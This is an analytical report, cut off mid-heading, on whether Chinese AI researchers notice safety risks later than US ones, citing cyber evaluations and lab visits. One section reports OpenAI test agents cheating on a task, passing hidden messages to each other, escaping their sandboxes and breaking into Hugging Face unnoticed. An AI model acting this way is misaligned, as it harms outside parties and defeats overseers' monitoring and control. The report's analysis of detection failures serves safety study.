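# How Chinese and US AI researchers weigh harm to society, and whether research culture affects how soon safety risks are noticed

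## The two claims and the background they need

The world's most capable AI systems come mainly from companies in the United States and China. Their researchers work with a new system before the public does, so they are well placed to be the first to notice that it could harm people, for instance by breaking into computer networks. In September 2026, a Chinese executive and a researcher at Oxford publicly raised the question of whether researchers in China notice such dangers later than researchers in the United States, and why. They gave much the same answer.

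On 17 September, Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, told reporters in Shanghai that US developers may be able to "feel" risks that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive, as Reuters reported in *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). He said US companies have so much computing power that, when it comes to the level of their models, "maybe only they themselves know where they are", and that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel the same risks. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal that month. She said AI progress is faster and further along in the United States, so staff at laboratories there "may see more dangerous things" than their Chinese counterparts do. Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, set her remark beside Xu's.

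Xu and Qian both described a possibility, and neither quotation includes an example of a danger that a US laboratory noticed and a Chinese one missed. Xu also has a commercial interest, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train advanced models, and faster development increases demand for it. That makes Qian's agreement more significant, but a plausible guess shared by two people is still weak evidence.

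They were responding to alarm in the United States. That same week, OpenAI had promised to regularly disclose any unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and executives including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were calling for slower development so that safeguards could catch up. Much of this alarm concerns *loss of control*, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. A related worry is *recursive self-improvement*, where AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, perhaps faster than people can check the results.

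### Exposure and norms

Xu and Qian both suggested that researchers notice dangers earlier because they work with more capable models, which can be called the *exposure explanation*. It concerns access to a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

Visitors to Chinese laboratories, among others, have also reported that Chinese and US researchers differ in how far they treat harm to society as their own concern. This difference leads to the *norms explanation*, which is that some researchers notice dangers earlier than others because their profession expects them to look for harm to society. This report uses *societal impact assessment* to mean any deliberate weighing of what a piece of research or a model may do to people outside the laboratory, from a test of a finished model to a paragraph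 in a paper about who might misuse a method.

Suppose a laboratory's best model cannot write a working attack on a web browser. However diligently its staff test, they will not find that ability, because they have had no exposure to a model that has it. Now suppose another laboratory's model can write the attack, but its staff measure only mathematics and ordinary programming. The ability goes unnoticed until a user stumbles on it, because the laboratory lacks norms that would lead staff to look for it. The same laboratory can lack exposure to one danger and norms for catching another, so evidence for one explanation is not evidence against the other.

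The two claims imply different remedies, though. If lack of exposure is the whole explanation, Chinese researchers need to see stronger models, or detailed and believable accounts of what others saw in them, and they will then notice the risks without other changes. Building faster could help in that case. If norms are the obstacle, a stronger model will add danger without making researchers more likely to notice it. It would help instead to change what researchers learn to look for, what their employers pay them to do, and what they must show before a release.

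Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026, *How China Thinks About AI*) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said they expect to piggyback on the work of US laboratories, which they see as already struggling with security and with alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend). This attitude fits neither explanation neatly. A laboratory that holds it will do less of its own work to find problems, as we would expect from the norms explanation, but it does so because it is behind, and that reason would weaken if it caught up. A habit that looks like national research culture may therefore be partly a result of being behind, and it is hard to separate the two by comparing the countries only as they are today.

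### How a risk comes to be noticed

Noticing a risk involves a chain of events. One well-documented case is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026.

1. **A capability exists.** Some model can do the harmful thing, whether or not anyone knows. Kimi K3 could carry out an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish, though not often.
2. **Someone tests for it or meets it by accident.** Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model completed it once and on average reached step 17, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026).
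3. **Someone reads the result as a danger.** One success in ten could pass for a failure. The two institutes took it to mean that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.
4. **Someone reports it.** The institutes published their findings on 23 July.
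5. **Others act.** Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, which left four days.

The deadline mattered because Kimi K3 was to become an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once others have downloaded copies, the developer can't shut them all down, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

The institutes ran a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as attack computer networks or help make a weapon. It was also a *third-party evaluation*, because the testers came from outside the company that built the model. Developers also run their own tests, and many report them in a *system card*, a document published with the model that also covers its risks and safeguards.

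The exposure explanation concerns whether a capability exists and whether people discover it by accident. Engineers who use a powerful model all day run into odd behaviour by chance, but only if the model is capable enough to produce it. The norms explanation concerns whether researchers deliberately look for such behaviour, how they interpret it and whether they report it. Whether others then act depends on both exposure and norms, and on many other factors, including law, competition and whether people trust whoever reports the behaviour.

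This makes a laboratory's silence about a danger hard to interpret. Its model may lack the capability, or nobody may have tested for it. Staff may also have seen the result and thought it harmless, or thought it alarming and kept it inside the company. A count of published warnings does not distinguish between these cases.

Of the five steps, background beliefs most affect how people interpret a result. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem into a story about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is close. In his account, China's political leaders don't start with such a story. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots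 and contact with the physical world, while American researchers more readily imagine a sudden explosion of software improving software. A model that speeds up AI research would look like a warning sign to someone with the American view and like a useful tool to someone with the Chinese view.

That contrast may be fading. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both remarks treat self-improvement as a goal, but they don't show whether the speakers also see a danger in it.

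The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (avoiding accidents and harm) and security (protection against attack or disorder). Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that this ambiguity makes Chinese discussions of AI safety harder to interpret. For example, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security and help hackers find weak points in software. An American laboratory's safety team would see the hacking as part of its job, but probably not the threat to ideological security.

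Chen gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make hacking easier, so a Chinese official could take a danger seriously because of American models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers in Beijing had also been preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. Since people in China had heard of these dangers, the exposure explanation has to be a narrower claim about what laboratory staff see first-hand. Xu put it this way when he spoke of risks that developers can feel.

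### Who the researchers are

"Chinese researchers" and "US researchers" loosely cover people in quite different jobs, and their jobs determine which of the five steps they can take part in.

Only company staff routinely handle a frontier model before its release. In the United States they work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies. In China they work at large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and at younger firms such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Companies in both countries also take on graduate students as interns, who may do serious research on a model without having any say over its release.

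University scientists mostly study models that are already public, but they supply many of the tests. Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, developed ExploitBench, one of the tests that the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3. In China, universities and companies can be closely linked. CAISI (2026) notes in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model that researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still credits some of Z.ai's models jointly to the company and the university. Chinese universities also have a growing number of AI safety specialists. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes this community in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

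State-backed institutes play a larger part in China, where some build models as well as study them. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, established in 2018, was among the first Chinese organisations to develop large language models. It has trained so many people who went on to other laboratories that admirers compare it to Whampoa, the military academy that produced many of China's generals in the 1920s. Huang Tiejun is one of the institute's leading figures. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his interest in machines that surpass the human brain back to a 2015 article, years before any laboratory in either country had a model whose behaviour could have prompted that interest.

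The US government's main body for testing models is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. China launched its self-described counterpart to such bodies, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Xu and Qian were talking about company laboratories. The views of a Tsinghua professor or a Beijing official on AI risk are therefore weak evidence of what an engineer at Moonshot believes, and the same is true of using Berkeley researchers' views to judge what people at OpenAI believe.

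### How far behind, and in what

The exposure explanation depends on a *capability gap*, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best US models on common measures. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score per model. Using data up to December 2025, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American by this measure, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

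A number like this is less precise than it looks. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o3, available since April, scored 146.8. On the central estimates, the Chinese model had still not caught up after more than seven months, but the margins of error overlap, so it may have.

Newer estimates are similar. In spring 2026, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and judged DeepSeek's next model, V4, to be about eight months behind the leading US models. The Decoder reports that the UK institute put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones from January 2026. The last two estimates don't compare countries, though many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

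Other measures show hardly any gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of web-page programming tests. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a broader index that month, but newer US models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September.

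Dangerous abilities matter more than general rankings in determining who sees dangers first, and Kimi K3 was far behind the best US models in those abilities. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. At worst, such a flaw lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. UK AISI / CAISI found that the most capable US models got that far on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. On the simulated network, the best US models reached step 28.5 on average, against Kimi K3's 17. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which is also closer to what a developer's own staff can see. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match its American rivals in everyday programming and still have little first-hand experience of the abilities that most worried them.

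All of these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Xu's remark that perhaps only the US companies know where they stand was about the others. If US laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese ones do, the gap in exposure is wider than any published estimate. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, mainly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation can shorten the gap, but the US developer has already seen the model that the other laboratory is learning from.

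A gap in computing power, usually called compute, lies behind the gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, from the US company xAI, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 80 times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ used for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, released nine months later, scored higher on Epoch's index, so compute is a poor measure of capability. The difference is smaller for other pairs of models. A speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 16 times the Kimi figure, but only about four times an equally speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

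A shortage of compute can also limit testing. Each of Kimi K3's ten attempts at the simulated network had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In a laboratory short of chips, testing competes for capacity with training the next model and serving customers. Chip supply is a constraint in China. Xu said on the same day that Huawei could not make enough AI computing equipment to meet domestic demand, and US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced American chips to Chinese companies.

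The constraint may be tightening. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

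## How access to stronger models changes what researchers see

A lag of several months affects who notices a danger only if the danger is hard to see in the older model. If hacking ability rose smoothly and everyone measured it, a laboratory half a year behind would see a milder version of the problem and could predict what was coming. The exposure explanation therefore also requires abilities that are nearly absent in one model and obvious in the next, and a period when only the developer's own staff can examine the new model. Tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran between April and December 2026 give good evidence on the first condition.

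### Why an ability can seem to appear at once

In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, on the 32-step network attack later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, only six more than the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But it completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

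Small differences in reliability, compounded over 32 steps, explain most of this. Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. It then completes the attack with probability *p*³², which is about 3% when *p* is 0.90, 19% when it is 0.95 and 52% when it is 0.98. Real models can retry a failed step, so the true figures differ, but the completion rate is still likely to rise steeply with *p*. In ten attempts, a laboratory whose model is at 0.90 would probably see no complete attack, while one whose model is at 0.98 would see about five.

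The weaker laboratory could still have seen some of this progress. If its staff had counted steps instead of completed attacks, they would have seen Opus 4.6 getting halfway. AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anyone with the public models of the time and a similar set of tasks could have found the same trend. They would have correctly predicted that capabilities would keep growing but underestimated how fast, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend.

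The same model can change considerably while outsiders are still studying the first results. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also got through a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. A developer's staff routinely see these intermediate versions, but outside testers depend on the developer to share them.

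The sharpest jump came at the end of the year, when AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a harder network it had built with stronger security and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. Someone who had only worked with GPT-5.6 Sol could have read about this behaviour but would have had no successful attack to study.

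AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now use. These points limit what we can learn from the test about attacks on real companies. They matter much less for comparing models, though we can't tell how far behind the older model was from its total failure on one network.

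### What testing takes

A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz. With GPT-6 Astra, it took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Any company that trains frontier models can afford either. The model itself, with its safeguards off, and a network worth attacking are the expensive parts. SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped AISI with Zero Energy.

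Repeated testing can still use a lot of compute, however, and a small budget can make a model look safer than it is. Mythos Preview was still improving when it used up AISI's token budget. Results also depend on how testers run the model. In an Anthropic experiment described in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), AI agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Agents that shared information found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. A laboratory short of chips could therefore underestimate how dangerous its model is because it never ran the model for long enough or with enough agents.

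### Six weeks with Mythos

Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model. Outsiders first heard of it by accident on 26 March. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, found about 3,000 unpublished items that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store, according to the website LM Market Cap. Draft posts among them described the model as "a step change" in performance.

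Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of companies and other organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, so that they could repair their software first. Willison (2026) wrote that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

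On these dates, Anthropic's staff had the model for a month before the leak and six weeks before the announcement, but they may have known about the danger for less time. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, from the much stronger version that Project Glasswing's members received in April. If staff were using something like the early version in February, the most worrying abilities emerged during those six weeks. Some outsiders argued that Mythos Preview was nothing special, and Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to tests of the weaker version.

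After 7 April, anyone could read about the model, including people in China, but not everyone could try it. Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes, and AISI published its own results. When the US Commerce Department placed export controls on the model's successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone for a while, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Restrictions like these keep a dangerous model away from attackers, but they also extend the period in which only a few Americans can see what it does.

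### An intrusion that OpenAI was slow to notice

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea that people who work with powerful models will see the danger first. The company was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one that it had built for internal research and did not intend to release. Trying to cheat on the test, AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate environments, but they had found a way to leave each other messages and were sharing what they learned.

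According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. While repairing it, security staff removed the message board without understanding what it was, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the repair did not know about the message board or what it meant. The agents began entering Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

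Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In a notice quoted in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026), the company called the intrusion "different from anything we had handled before". OpenAI did not investigate until an alert on 19 July. It connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

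The people with the most exposure to the model had the first evidence about seven weeks before they understood it, and a company with no access to the model was the first to tell the public that something was wrong. Someone had come across the capability by accident, but the laboratory failed to recognize the result as a danger and alert the people in charge. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion. This was a failure of procedure at a leading US laboratory, and access to a stronger model would not have fixed it.

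The case still gives the exposure explanation some support. Nobody without such a model could have seen this behaviour on this scale, and the model's existence became public only because of the accident. A Chinese engineer using the public products would also have seen little sign of the behaviour. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

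Chance and habit are hard to separate here too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents that drove the incident were also using exceptionally large amounts of computation. OpenAI ran into the problem because it was testing for dangerous abilities, with reduced safeguards and very hard tasks. A laboratory that did no such testing would have avoided this accident but also missed the chance to learn from it.

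*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases they used basic methods, such as passwords or keys left exposed. All four companies are American, as the exposure explanation would predict. But a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to reuse an exposed password, so Chinese labs that run agents in a similar way could have the same problem with the models they already have.

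### A discovery that outsiders cannot examine

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they described the weaknesses as mathematical and no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

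This is a very clear case of exposure. Two companies with different staff made the same kind of finding, which suggests that the capability of their models mattered more than anything specific to one workplace. Both companies also test cryptographic ability before a release, so their staff were looking for it. The phrase "recent months" is too vague to establish how long they knew before anyone else.

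Outsiders had some warning that models were moving toward this capability. In July, Anthropic published two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic included technical details that a researcher in Beijing could study. The December statement contains little more than the fact that weaknesses exist and advice to move to newer standards.

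Official accounts weren't much clearer. On 2 December, three US agencies had said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. A Chinese laboratory reading all this would know that it ought to test its own models for cryptographic ability, but not what a worrying result looks like or whether its models are close to one.

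Withholding the details of a flaw that attackers could use may protect the public, but other researchers then have to trust that the danger is real, and trust between American companies and Chinese researchers is limited. Secrecy may therefore preserve the difference in perception that Xu described.

### Warnings from inside US laboratories

The cryptography statement followed warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that the public could not yet use. On 26 August, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said it expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. It had paused part of its newest models' training and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. The next day, the two companies joined Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others in an open letter. They warned that organisations had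 only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It would release the model widely but at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). As the title indicates, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and a warning that a product is dangerously capable can also serve as advertising.

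Two things make the warnings more credible than the marketing motive alone would suggest. First, pausing training is expensive, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Second, three months after the September warning about Astra, AISI's tests on Zero Energy gave independent evidence that the model was far better at hacking than its predecessor. The warning was therefore accurate about the capability, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

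But lawyers and executives have a say in these company statements, so we learn less from them about what ordinary OpenAI engineers notice at work. The late-May observation is one of the few examples of what those engineers notice, and the ones who made it did not raise a wider alarm.

### What people can learn without a frontier model

Chinese laboratories have had some direct contact with American models, including models not officially available to them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of holding millions of exchanges with Claude through thousands of accounts to train their own models, Axios reported. Anthropic competes with these companies, but if its accusation is right, their staff have seen a great deal of what Claude produces. Illegal resellers also sell access to AI models, and the NCSC has linked these resellers to cyberattacks.

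This kind of access is useful but limited. It covers only models already on sale, with safeguards in place, and Mythos Preview was never on sale. Collecting answers to train a model is also different from testing for dangerous behaviour, so someone with a million of Claude's answers to programming questions may never have asked it to attack anything.

A better reason to doubt the exposure explanation is that much of the danger is visible in weaker models. In August 2026, the security company XBOW found that several cheaper models, including Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, now did well at many hacking tasks that worry policymakers. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, told CyberScoop that six months earlier, models of this class would get lost in a long task. Because these models are cheap, a user can now run them many times, and with repeated runs they sometimes outperform frontier models.

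This is also a threshold, but Z.ai's engineers were in an excellent position to see it because they had the model before anyone else did. If they missed this danger, lack of exposure can't explain why. More likely, they did not look for it or did not run the model for long enough.

In November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. A researcher in any country could have foreseen this kind of harm by testing models that anyone can download.

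Mythos Preview was less of a break with the past than the alarm around it implied. AI systems were already getting rapidly better at finding unknown software flaws, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS. Axios noted in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that researchers could find many of the same bugs without any such model. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own system beat Mythos in several tests, and the Japanese company Sakana AI also claimed to match Mythos by switching between publicly available models. Both firms were selling a rival product, so their claims call for some caution. Even so, a capable team without Mythos could have come close enough to its abilities to see the problem.

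Researchers do seem to need frontier models to see some abilities. Zero Energy completely defeated GPT-5.6 Sol, and the companies say that tests of unreleased models uncovered the cryptographic weaknesses. The exposure explanation therefore works well for the newest and most extreme abilities but poorly for ordinary hacking, from which the NCSC was already seeing harm.

It also assumes that Chinese developers have no private models much stronger than their public ones, which is hard to check. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good systems that they keep private. If so, some of them have seen more than they could from their public models. Much has happened inside American companies with models that nobody outside had heard of, and in principle the same could happen in Shenzhen.

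### How people in China reacted to Mythos

Chinese laboratories could read about Mythos Preview but not buy it, which makes it a useful test of whether people must experience a danger first-hand to take it seriously. If they must, the announcement should have made little impression in China.

By August, Chinese officials were privately anxious about Anthropic's Mythos, which they could not get and feared could become an offensive cyber weapon, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three earlier developments. In June, Zhou Haibing, a vice-minister at China's main planning agency, promised to strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on AI oversight. In July, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. That month, Xi Jinping, China's leader,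 called for early warning of AI risks and for AI that always remains under human control. Neither Xi nor Zhou mentions Mythos in the remarks ChinaTalk reports, so those remarks may owe as much to concerns that Beijing already had.

A weapon that an American company has and China lacks is a traditional security problem, and a government can worry greatly about it without worrying that a Chinese model might do harm by accident. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both concerns. The report of possible export limits is more telling because it suggests that regulators had begun to see China's own models as potentially dangerous, at least in foreign hands.

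There is much less evidence about engineers. The clearest example is Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, who told Elon Musk on the social network X in June that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year. He presented Mythos as a standard to reach. He may also have been worried by it, but he would not have said so in a public boast to a rival. One post by a founder does not show how Z.ai's staff feel, let alone Chinese researchers in general.

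Releases are better evidence of what companies did with the knowledge. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 after the Mythos announcement, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. A ChinaTalk contributor saw no sign of close official scrutiny in either case. By then, news of Mythos had reached the top of the Chinese government, but it had not visibly changed how Chinese companies released their models. The companies might have been more careful if they had used a stronger model themselves, or if a rule or professional habit had obliged them to ask whether their own models were approaching the same abilities.

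Some of the response may have been private. According to one ChinaTalk contributor, developers in China regularly talk to regulators informally and would probably seek quiet approval before releasing a model as powerful as Mythos. Another contributor saw a weakness in this arrangement because the people who know enough about the technology to brief the government on a dangerous model also have a stake in the AI race.

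## What researchers in each country regard as their job

News of Mythos Preview did not visibly change Chinese releases, perhaps partly because the people who build the models don't think it is their job to ask what a model could do to society. The best-known evidence for this comes from a single trip in late April and early May 2026, when a group of writers and researchers from the United States and Britain spent nine days visiting AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Several of them published accounts.

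Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, asked Chinese researchers about the economics and long-term social risks of AI. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that they were far less likely than American researchers to have sophisticated opinions on these subjects or to want to influence what happened. He thought they saw such questions as a "category error". One researcher answered him by citing the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States.

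Kevin Xu had a similar impression. He wrote in his newsletter, *Interconnected*, that the researchers he met all believed AI should not do bad things, but thought their government could and should ensure that it didn't. When the visitors asked for a definition of AGI, researchers at different laboratories cheerfully gave the same answer, that AGI is when AI can replace them. *Mandate of AI* (Afra Wang, 2026) described people who worked on the technology with "almost monastic intensity" and, unlike many in Silicon Valley, did not imagine that they were responsible for the fate of humanity.

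Alex Colville, then at the China Media Project, gave the most detail about safety work, in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. Technicians at Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the company was short of computing power. One of them said he worried more about jobs than existential risks.

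Colville also met a developer who trained AI agents and struggled most with stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. Technicians at the companies had worked on such problems for months before China's internet regulator issued its opinions on the safe use of agents.

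Chinese engineers see it as their job to deal with harmful behaviour in their own products, but leave the consequences for society to others. Matt White of the Linux Foundation, who travelled with Lambert, makes a similar distinction in *Eight Days in China*. He writes that most major Chinese laboratories employ safety researchers, but that their work centres on moderating content, complying with regulations and preventing misuse. He heard little of the talk about existential danger that is common at Anthropic and OpenAI. A laboratory with these habits would probably notice an agent that breaks into websites during training, but would be less likely to test for an ability that none of its products has yet shown.

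### One trip, several accounts

These accounts agree, but they are not independent, so it is safer to treat them as one observation reported by several witnesses. The writers sat in many of the same meetings, so one remark can turn up in several articles. They also helped each other write. Afra Wang quotes Lambert and thanks him for reading her draft. Colville thanks her for comments on an early version and Kevin Xu for remembering the details of a crucial conversation. Both men borrowed her word "monastic".

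The witnesses' accounts depend heavily on how they interpreted what they heard. Kevin Xu heard wonder in the answer about being replaced by AI, while Afra Wang heard "the wisdom of what not to say" in front of foreigners who might write it down. White, who was on much the same trip, reports that nobody he met described their work on agents as a way to replace colleagues.

The visitors met a few people at each company, and the hosts had reasons to choose those people carefully. Colville warns that the sources were doing their best to make a good impression. The Beijing News, which covered the trip, quoted an anonymous source who called it a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Some conversations took place over pizza or dinner, but others were in large conference rooms, where the visitors looked like foreign dignitaries, according to Kevin Xu.

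Many of the people the group met were interns, mostly doctoral students in their mid-20s who stayed for a year or two. They had the same access to data and computing power as full-time staff, but probably no say over releases. The group had also asked to meet mainly core researchers, so a company's safety specialists may not have attended.

Lambert described Chinese laboratories as respectful of each other, with little of the tribalism he knew from home. A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories replied on Interconnects that the tribalism was real, and that people probably had not wanted to show it to a visitor. If so, they could also have hidden their worries.

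The comparison is also limited because none of the travellers asked a matched group of Americans the same questions. They compared young Chinese engineers with the American researchers they knew or had heard of, and the best known are often those who talk most about the future. A 25-year-old in San Francisco who spends the day making a model run faster might also have little to say about AI and society.

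Some of the evidence is credible despite these objections. The Moonshot technicians probably meant it when they said safety research is overrated, because a host who wanted to please Western visitors would be unlikely to say that. The developer's account of trouble with hacking agents is also believable, because the developer was admitting a difficulty. The claim that Chinese researchers in general lack opinions about social risk is much weaker, and several have expressed such opinions in public.

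### Chinese researchers who do speak

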